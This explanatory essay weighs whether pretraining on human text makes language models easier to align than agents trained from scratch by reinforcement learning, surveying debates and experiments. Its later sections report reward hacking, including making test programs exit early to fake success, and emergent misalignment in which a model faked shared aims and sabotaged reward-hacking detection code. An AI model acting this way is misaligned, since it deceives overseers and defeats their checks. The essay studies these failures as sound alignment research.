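# Does pretraining on human data make language models easier to align than agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning?

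## How do language models and from-scratch agents each learn what to do?

Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict human writing, and their developers then train them further. Some other AI systems learn without any human examples. They begin with random behaviour and learn by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, disagree about how much this difference matters. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think that training an AI first on human writing makes it much easier to align. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it helps far less. Steven Byrnes accepts that it has made today's models safer, but he expects later AI not to rely on it.

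### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The developer collects a huge body of text, most of it written by people, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make that token slightly more likely in that context. Knowing grammar, facts and characters' motives helps the model predict the next token, so a model that learns to predict well also learns a great deal about people.

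The model uses the same probabilities to act. To write, it draws a token from them, adds the token to the text and repeats. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes pretraining as converting observations into behaviour, which he finds odd because nothing similar happens in people. Someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding may try it too, but seeing a despised acquaintance do it makes them less inclined to. People imitate when they want to, whereas a pretrained model imitates because that is how it produces text.

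Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Part of it is further imitation, in which developers collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them, using the same measure of error as in pretraining (*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). The rest is reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error. The model writes a whole answer, the answer receives a score, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human ratings, usually through a second model that predicts them, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

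Byrnes uses made-up figures to illustrate how much each training stage contributes to a model's ability to write a hard mathematical proof. A randomly initialised network might produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, RL on ratings to 1%, and RL on checkable answers to 30%. The jump from 1% to 30% is the one a user would notice, but pretraining supplied 47 of the 50 powers of ten. Byrnes concludes that post-training mostly picks out patterns the pretrained model already has, though he adds that this may stop being true if developers scale up RL far enough.

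### From base models to AlphaZero

Existing systems vary in how much of their behaviour comes from human examples. Base models, which have only been pretrained, draw on them most. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. A chat assistant is a base model trained further on sample answers and human ratings. A language model that has had heavy RL on tasks like programming and mathematics still starts from human text, but more of its skill comes from reinforcing its own successful attempts.

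AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is not a language model, but it was also trained in two stages. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then copied its weights into a second network and trained that network by reinforcement learning (RL) in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second network beat the first in more than 80% of their games. However, the first network was more useful in the full program, which also looks ahead by search. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL favors a single best one.

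Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random weights and had it play 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero followed within months. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules of each game, and after four hours of training it was outplaying Stockfish, a leading chess program. MuZero was not given the rules and learned its own model of what its moves would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that it matched AlphaZero at the board games and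 set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero are from-scratch agents, trained by RL from a random start with no human examples to imitate. They are also narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that although AlphaZero's method works across games, what it learns in one game does not transfer to another, so a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton nevertheless expect the next generation of general agents to learn mainly from experience.

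### A wallet on the pavement

An invented example shows what each kind of training does in a single step. An AI finds a wallet and can return it or keep it. The AI stores one number, called a logit, for each action. To get the probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The learning rate, which scales every step, is 1.

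Suppose first that the AI learns by imitation and observes a person returning the wallet. Each logit changes by the observed value minus the predicted probability. The observed value is 1 for returning the wallet and 0 for keeping it, and the AI had predicted 0.5 for each, so the logit for returning rises by 0.5 and the logit for keeping falls by 0.5. The new probability of returning the wallet is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 73%.

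Now suppose the AI learns by RL, with a reward of 1 for keeping the wallet and 0 for returning it. It has nobody to watch, so it must try something. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) analyse the simplest version of the update in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. The logit of the chosen action changes by the reward times one minus that action's probability, and the logit of the other action drops by the reward times its own probability. Suppose both actions start with a probability of 0.5. If the AI keeps the wallet, the logit for keeping rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the logit for returning falls by 0.5. If it returns the wallet, the reward is 0 and neither logit changes. On average, then, the logit for keeping rises by 0.25 and the logit for returning falls by 0.25, which raises the probability of keeping the wallet to e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about 62%.

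Neither rule inherently favors honesty. If the person had kept the wallet, imitation would have raised the probability of keeping it to 73%, and if the reward had been for returning it, reinforcement learning would have raised the probability of returning it to 62%. So the case for pretraining depends on what human writing contains and whether it is a better guide than the rewards that programmers manage to write down.

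The size of the shift also depends on the starting point. If pretraining has already reduced the chance of keeping the wallet to 1%, the same reward for keeping it produces an average shift of only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, because the AI so rarely tries that action. A good starting point slows the effect of a bad reward, but Mei and colleagues prove that in simple choice problems like this one, the algorithm eventually settles on the action with the highest reward, whatever it preferred at first. Real post-training stops long before that point, and developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the pretrained model. How much of the pretrained preference remains therefore depends partly on how long and how hard they train.

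### What "easier to align" could mean

An AI is alignable if its developers can use the methods they have to get it to pursue what they intend, and to keep doing so in new situations. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes the technical problem as working out what source code and training environments a programmer should use to get a general AI to try to do X, or to care about Y for its own sake.

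People who argue about pretraining often treat three claims as one: that the AI knows what people value, that it acts on this knowledge now, and that it will continue to do so when it is far more capable or meets situations unlike its training. The first is the weakest claim, because knowing what someone wants doesn't imply wanting them to get it. A pickpocket knows that the owner wants the wallet back. In an example from Byrnes, an observer learns what a man called Ahmed wants as he queues for ice cream, but may not care whether he gets it.

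The claim that a model behaves well now is stronger than the claim that it will continue to, and developers can at least test current behaviour. Lasting good behaviour is much harder to check because raters can't distinguish kindness that will last from kindness that will give way at the first good opportunity. Byrnes still thinks pretraining improves the odds that good behaviour will last, since the people in human text who behave well mostly continue to do so when circumstances change. That argument is about where the behaviour came from, and no test of a model's current behaviour could establish it.

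### The boat and the coin

Two game-playing agents became the standard illustrations of how RL goes wrong. The older one, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

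This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. The learning itself had worked. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for targets had made going in circles the best policy. Clark and Amodei gave an early, small version of the argument for human data when they proposed, among other remedies, imitating human players, since nearly all of them would try to finish the race.

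Pretraining on human data does not rule out reward hacking once RL begins, but pretrained models differ in how readily they learn it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. RL produced less hacking than the researchers expected, and they suspect this is because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. When they trained models on examples instead, GPT-OSS models generalized hacking much more readily.

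In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the designers' goal exactly. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

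Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in new situations, but pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training and no longer does. The problem can be hard to see in success rates, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference could come from the standard agent being better at dodging lava and monsters.

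More varied training greatly improved the agent's behaviour, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere. Imitating human players would not obviously have had the same effect, because a person playing the original levels also runs to the right every time, and an agent copying those games could not tell whether the person wanted the coin or the right-hand edge. Pretraining could add breadth, since human writing describes many people who want coins and few who want to reach the right-hand edge of a screen.

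### Two differences at once

Imitative learning and RL are closely related. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats training on examples as a special case of RL where the actions come from a fixed collection and every recorded action counts as equally good. *GFT* (2026) similarly finds that imitation is RL with a reward of 1 for matching the expert exactly and 0 for anything else, provided each update is divided by the probability of the chosen action. In the wallet example, a reward for returning the wallet, as the person did, gives an average shift of 0.25. Dividing that by the action's probability of 0.5 gives 0.5, the same shift as in the imitative step.

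A pretrained language model and a from-scratch agent differ in both the source of their data and their training signal. The language model learns from human text and is rewarded for matching it, while the agent learns from its own attempts and is rewarded for good outcomes. The data source and the training signal can vary separately. RL on human ratings takes its signal from people but applies it to text that the model wrote. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy moves, but the moves came from its own search. In a side experiment, its developers also trained several networks purely on a fixed set of its finished games, which is imitative learning without human examples.

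Comparisons that seem to isolate the effect of human data often change both the source of the examples and the training signal. The AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network but lost to it within the first day of training. One learned by copying human moves and the other by playing itself and being rewarded for winning, so the result cannot show how much the data and the training signal each contributed. Alignment comparisons have the same problem. If a language model behaves better than a from-scratch agent, the reason may be the human text, or it may be that pretraining doesn't train the model to bring about outcomes. In the second case, a model that imitated harmless machine-written text might behave just as well. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the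 source of the examples while keeping the training signal fixed, and then do the reverse.

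## Do models trained on human text take on human values, or only learn about them?

Pope and Belrose argue that models trained on human text take on human values. In their November 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, partly because they think an AI can easily learn human values. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), Pope is more concerned about what people will do with the technology, such as censoring each other more effectively, than about a malicious "ghost in the machine".

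The full case for pretraining starts from the many judgements in human writing about what is kind, fair or cruel. A model cannot predict that writing well without representing those judgements. The values behind them are simple and widely shared, so the model learns them early, before it can do anything dangerous. Since the model acts by producing what it predicts, its knowledge of values shapes its behaviour. Post-training then only has to bring out the decent behaviour that is already there.

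Critics mostly accept that a model will learn what people value. They doubt that this knowledge will govern what it does.

### The genie that understood the wish

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to illustrate the alignment problem with servants who obey too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron.

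GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, usually did what its users meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) took this as evidence that one part of alignment was easier than MIRI had expected. GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked whether an outcome was good or bad, about as reliably as an ordinary person, whereas an AI could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought that developers could soon use such answers as a working measure of human values, which MIRI had described as hard to write down. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

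Soares replies, in a passage Barnett quotes, that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, watch some people and work out what they value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care." Barnett thinks this leaves out half of the older argument. In 2016 Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". On Barnett's reading, the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" also originally described a genie that did care about the goal its programmers had given it and pursued it exactly, but that goal was not what they had intended.

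Barnett seems to be right about the history, but the measure he describes could work well on ordinary questions and still fail on questions that a clever system has chosen to exploit its errors. Zack Davis explains why in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. Suppose a powerful planning system scores its plans by asking a language model whether they are good. Doomimir points out that the planner will then look for plans that fool the language model, just as it would look for plans that fool a human judge.

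### Simple enough for a child

Pope and Belrose argue that human values cannot be very complex because almost everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. Science can be more complex because specialists can each master a small part of it. They also write that if an AI learns morality before it becomes powerful, it will want to help people keep it moral.

However, Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, credits evolution with most of what parents seem to achieve. He thinks people are born with drives that lead them to feel compassion, fit in and copy those they admire. He guesses that these drives would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode to write down, and says nobody knows what those lines are. So how quickly children learn may show only that human values are simple for a learner who already has human drives. Seth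 Herd, commenting on Byrnes's post, points to sociopaths who had a normal upbringing. They heard the same moral lessons as everyone else, and many could presumably recite them.

A language model may not need the drives, because adults have written down a vast number of moral judgements, and a model can learn to reproduce them without going through childhood. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of the essay, accepts that AI systems should have little difficulty imitating human value judgements, including people's uncertainty about them. That is enough to support the claim that values are easy to learn about.

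The claim about order is shakier. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, changes whatever reduces the error or raises the reward. It does not specifically protect values that the model learned early. Those values could fade if a more capable way of working scores just as well with different aims. They could also persist, since training makes small changes to what is already there, and argument alone does not settle which happens.

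### From expecting to doing

Byrnes is pessimistic about AI overall, but he argues that a pretrained model imitates without wanting to, and this gives optimists their best reason to think that learned values steer behaviour. He says models differ from people in this way because, in people, predicting is separate from acting. Someone watching a friend pour tea predicts sights and sounds, but those predictions are not the muscle commands they would need to pour it themselves.

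A pretrained language model has no such gap, because its predictions are about tokens and its actions are tokens. If it gives a 90% probability to an honest woman in a story handing in a wallet she finds, it will have her hand it in nine times out of ten when it writes the story. It doesn't separately decide whether to do what an honest woman would do. Byrnes adds that a brain keeps expectations and desires apart, whereas nothing in a language model's basic design separates expecting the next token to be "a" from wanting it to be "a". Any such separation would have to emerge during training, and people disagree about whether it does.

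On this account, a model's knowledge of how a decent person would continue a text is already a tendency to continue it that way, provided the text has set up a decent person. The same mechanism reproduces liars and bullies when the text sets them up. Doomimir similarly objects that an obedient GPT-4 would just as readily claim to be a cat or a rock if its instructions were different. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to produce many characters, and developers rely on post-training to make it play one of them dependably. Post-training also weakens the link between what a model predicts and what it does, though Byrnes thought in 2023 that most of a model's inclinations still came from pretraining.

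Belrose replied to Byrnes that she did not see why these differences between brains and models mattered for safety. She denies that her case depends on language models at all, and she doubts that people separate beliefs from desires so cleanly. Her reply concedes more than it needs to, because language models imitate directly, which supports her case.

### Predicting people and being like them

Yudkowsky thinks that a system can predict people very well without resembling them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he asks what it would take to predict all the text on the internet. That text might include a list in which each line gives a number and then the two primes that multiply to give it, such as 3,233, 53 and 61. The person who wrote that line could pick 53 and 61 and multiply them, but the model gets 3,233 first and has to find the factors, which becomes extremely hard as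 the numbers grow. Scientists learn their results by running experiments, but the model has to guess what they found. Predicting a person's mistakes also takes more ability than making them. An actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors is not equally prone to error herself.

Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is different from being human, and harder, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do. In the comments he explains that he was mainly arguing against the belief that a system trained on human text can never become smarter than the people who wrote it. His examples refute that belief, but they give weaker support to the idea that models think in alien ways, because the hardest possible version of a task is little evidence of how a real model handles the parts it can manage.

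In his reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human ratings, agrees that a model trained to the limit would be far smarter than people and think very differently, but he asks how models would work before then. A model could forecast a news story directly, or it could predict how a person would reason about the story step by step and take that person's conclusion. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected AI to transform the world while it was still an open empirical question which method worked better.

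He also uses a game to show that a task's difficulty can mislead us about the ability of a program trained on it. In his version of rock, paper, scissors, each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the code. A program that wins a third of its games has not come close to doing so, and it would be odd to call it brilliant because its task was hard. Another commenter adds that computing power is limited, and that the way to predict a person's systematic errors with the least computation is often to run through the process that causes them. This pushes a model towards thinking like the people it predicts, at least where their thinking takes little computation to copy.

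None of this shows that the model cares about what those people care about. Davis discusses this question in a second dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). Doomimir says that predicting the conversation in a bar does not make anyone drunk, and that being drunk would make predicting it harder. Simplicia responds with the example of a small network that researchers trained to predict the answers to sums in clock arithmetic, where 10 plus 5 is 3. The network learned a procedure that also solved sums it had never seen, so training it to predict arithmetic had made it do arithmetic. Doomimir replies that arithmetic takes only knowledge, whereas being nice also involves wanting certain things.

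Simplicia does not mind whether the actress is really drunk, as long as she stays in character. Her better point is that a randomly initialised network has no aims of its own before training, unlike the captured alien Doomimir imagined in the first dialogue, who learns her lines to avoid punishment. A reader of *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* similarly objected that the comparison assumes a little agent inside GPT-4 with its own goals. Doomimir's answer does not depend on the alien, because he expects training for ever more powerful systems to produce consequentialist search. Such a search chooses whatever actions are expected to achieve a goal, and knowing how nice people talk does not determine what that goal will be.

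Yudkowsky and Soares kept to this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods will have strange motives that nobody intended. Soares had argued in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that people who get a powerful enough AI's motives wrong will die and have no chance to retrain it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether strange motives must be fatal. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AIs with such motives to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but are still reliable enough to use. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien drives could behave safely, though he calls relying on this "extremely dangerous" once they are smarter than people.

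### The shoggoth

The shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, has become shorthand for the pessimists' side of this dispute. Lovecraft's shoggoths are shapeless creatures covered in eyes, which their makers bred as slaves and which later rebelled. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew a language model as a shoggoth, and the same model after training on human ratings as a shoggoth in a smiley-face mask. Tetraspace meant that this training made chatbots more pleasant to use but only hid how alien they were, according to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*. Another user, anthrupad, drew a more detailed version in February 2023. In it, pretraining produces the monster, training on sample answers gives it a human face, and human ratings add a small smiley.

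People use the shoggoth image to make two claims. The modest one is that a friendly assistant is only one of many characters the network can produce, so its friendliness is little evidence about the others. Pope and Belrose's argument is compatible with this claim. The bolder one is that the network has aims of its own, which it pursues whichever character it is playing. Yudkowsky has used the image in this bolder sense. A participant in the discussion of *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* quotes him as saying that "the actual shoggoth has a motivation Z".

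The LessWrong user who began that discussion suggests instead that a model is a giant pile of masks with no face underneath. If a model did have a hidden goal, such as making paperclips, it would nudge the world towards that goal whichever character it played. Characters that pull in conflicting directions, with no such shared leaning, would therefore be evidence against a hidden goal. So would a study of the network's internals that found no goal staying active from one character to the next.

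Some people in the discussion think the hidden goal is something close to predicting the next token well. A model with this goal would have a reason to fill its own output with text that is easy to predict. Base models do sometimes repeat one phrase over and over, but they become useless when they do, which does not look like skilful pursuit of a goal. Simplicia compares it to a simple program stuck in a loop.

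The bolder claim is harder to test when it is about future models. One commenter in the same discussion thinks that the process choosing between characters has no real goals yet, but will acquire them once it is generally intelligent. Doomimir goes further and doubts that any safe test exists, since a con man who borrows five dollars may pay it back in the hope of borrowing more. That is a fair warning about trusting good behaviour too far, but it also means that good behaviour can never count as evidence against the shoggoth view. Someone who holds that view would need to name another observation that would count against it.

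### The thumbs-up button

If pretraining does supply decent characters, post-training still has to pick one and keep it. Pope and Belrose are confident about this because developers can adjust a network's weights directly, which nobody can do to a child's brain. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would tend to dismantle and repurpose the circuits behind the plan. Byrnes notes that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, though he thinks brains learn by a cruder method. A more direct difficulty is that an AI with a bad goal may see that it has to score well for now, and if it does, training has no error to correct.

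In one of two problems that Marks raises in the comments on Byrnes's post, a model has learned from human text that its overseers press a thumbs-up button when they like an answer, and throughout post-training they press it exactly when they are happy. The model could come to value people's happiness or the pressing of the button, and it would get the same reward either way. Marks does not think that pretraining clearly favours happiness, since both ideas are simple for a model that knows enough about the world, and this model learned about the button from pretraining in the first place. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's training did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand edge. With the button, though, the two goals might not lead to different behaviour until the model is powerful enough to press it itself.

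His other problem arises when the wrong goal earns more reward than the right one. Suppose a model is trained on 100 requests. On 90 of them, the honest answer also looks best and earns a thumbs-up. On the other 10, the honest answer is a disappointing "I couldn't find out", which earns nothing, while a convincing fabrication earns a thumbs-up. A model that cares about the person scores 90, and a model that cares about looking good scores 100, so RL will push towards the second. Marks writes that "good priors won't save us" in such a case, meaning that a good starting tendency will not survive a reward that consistently works against it.

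In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia suggests that a few bad ratings might do little harm, because image classifiers can learn to read handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty random ones. But the classifiers succeed only if the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. In the ten requests above, the raters all make the same mistake, so collecting more ratings would only reinforce the mistake.

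Pretraining can still delay the effects of a bad reward. As in the wallet example, a bad reward changes a model slowly if the model rarely does what is rewarded, so developers could stop training before the behavior becomes a habit. Marks considers this possibility, but he wants a stronger argument that the model would already be reliable enough by then. He also worries that the problem could appear suddenly, because training can reward tricking the overseers only once a model is clever enough to do it well.

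## What do experiments show about the effect of pretraining, and does it last?

A clean test would compare how easily developers could align two equally capable AIs, one pretrained on human writing and one trained from scratch by RL. Nobody can run this test, because nobody has built a from-scratch agent as general as a language model. The agents that learned Go, CoastRunners and CoinRun could each play only the game they were trained on. Developers also have no other way to train an assistant that they could use for comparison. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in its summary of the *persona selection model* that it "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

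The evidence is indirect. Researchers have changed what a model reads in pretraining, or trained a pretrained model badly to see how much of its good behaviour survives. These experiments can show whether the content of pretraining matters and how well its effects last, but not how a general AI would behave without pretraining.

### One percent of the text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) kept the training method fixed and varied the text about AI in the training data. Their models had 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material. One model was trained on this text unchanged. For another, the researchers replaced most documents that discuss AI, about 9% of the total. Two more were trained on the unchanged text plus invented documents about AI systems,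 which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's invented documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. These documents looked like news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

To score the models, the researchers told each one that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or only appear to follow them while staying loyal to the assistant's values. The misaligned action always brings something useful for many different aims, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks that action, so a lower score is better and random guessing would give 50%.

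The invented documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question on each side. A good score on these questions might mean only that the model had learned the answers. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and no invented documents matched them.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
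|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents suggests that the model learned something general about how an AI assistant behaves. The top two rows fit poorly with Pope and Belrose's argument, which rests on the many moral judgements in human writing. The model trained on ordinary human writing did only slightly better than guessing, and it did better when the researchers removed what people had written about AI. A model that is told it is an AI seems to draw on what people have said about AIs, much of which concerns machines that deceive their makers or turn on them.

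All four models learned by predicting text, so the differences between them come from what the text contained. Other language models wrote the documents that helped most. Those models had learned from human writing, so the result doesn't mean developers can do without it, but it does suggest they can improve on what they find on the internet.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The advantage lasted. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs. But the model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AIs also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one. The researchers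 suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the pretraining text contains many examples of it, as other work on toxic text has found.

Adding the documents late in pretraining, and in much smaller quantity, worked almost as well as including them throughout. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished model chose badly 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% when it had trained on them throughout. This result gives little support to Pope and Belrose's hope that an AI will be safer if it learns morality early.

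Answering a two-choice quiz is also very different from working as an agent, and models this small can't carry out long tasks. The researchers could afford only one training run for each condition. The safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI. This may make pretraining look more important than it would if post-training had targeted those behaviors. Most importantly, they didn't use RL on checkable answers, which is now standard at the leading companies and is the kind of training most likely to undo the benefits of pretraining.

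### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of narrow training could make a well-behaved model behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the trained model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

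Training on data other than code can also cause this misalignment. In one follow-up, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation in which post-training picks one of the many characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably not a competent and ethical helper, so training on such examples makes malicious characters more likely, and a malicious character also says malicious things about politics and philosophy. The same reasoning would also explain why a model trained to use archaic names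 for birds began to say that the United States has 38 states, since a person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

The account also predicts that training on insecure code won't cause broad misalignment if the user in the training data asks for insecure code, because writing it then shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Researchers have tried this, and the model learns to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. They call the technique inoculation prompting.

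Evidence from inside the networks fits the account fairly well. *Activation Steering* added a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original Llama model to the badly trained one. The score on a test of honesty, which the bad training had lowered from 56.3% to 46.2%, rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. The model's internal representation of honesty had evidently survived, and the training had changed how much the model used it. But misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so the training had changed more than the model's honesty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a pretrained model's internal response to a question could help predict how badly the model would answer it after narrow training, which suggests that pretraining influences which questions the model then answers badly.

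Both sides of the argument can use these results. Optimists can say that the models rely on a human understanding of character, in which honesty, care and competence tend to go together, so the effects of good training should spread as those of bad training do. An agent trained from scratch and rewarded for insecure code would have no villainous character to adopt. Pessimists can reply that 6,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model adopt one. Tice and colleagues also report that the helpful documents in their pretraining data gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

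Some of the villains in pretraining data are AIs. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", the model continued with making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would encourage that goal. It is the stock example in writing about AI takeover, and presumably appeared many times in the model's pretraining data. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains an assistant's behaviour. They leave open the possibility that a "shoggoth", an agent with its own goals, is playing the Assistant and could give the same answers in all of these experiments.

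### Rewarded for cheating

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples by hand. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that ordinary RL could have the same effect. They further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it reports success. They then trained it with RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models and knew to be vulnerable to these cheats.

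The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse things that it had not been rewarded for. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Training on human ratings of ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

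Inoculation worked here too. When the instructions during RL said that cheating was acceptable, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped generalising to sabotage and deceit. This is hard to explain without something like the persona account, because the actions and rewards were much the same and only their apparent meaning had changed. Cheating seems to be able to push a pretrained model towards a bad persona, whereas the CoastRunners agent had no persona that circling its lagoon could change. This adds a way for training to go wrong, but it also gives developers another way to repair it.

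### How far reward can pull a model

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers often add to RL, makes it possible to calculate how much of a good start should survive. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y before RL begins, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Training looks for the new set of probabilities π that gives the highest value of

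average reward − β × (divergence of π from π₀).

The divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y). It is zero if nothing has changed. The weight β sets how much drifting costs. The best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The two factors represent the two sides of the dispute. Pretraining, together with any imitation that follows it, supplies π₀, and the reward multiplies it.

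Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks before RL, and cheating gets 1 more unit of reward than honest work. With β = 1, the weight on cheating is multiplied by e¹, which raises it from 0.1 to about 0.27, while the weight on honest work stays at 0.9. After RL, the model cheats on 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.9), or about 23%, of tasks. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the model cheats on more than 99.9% of tasks.

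Pretraining helps by making cheating rare at the start, but weakening the penalty modestly can cancel even a very large advantage, because β is inside the exponential. If the model initially cheats once in a million tasks, it ends up cheating about 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

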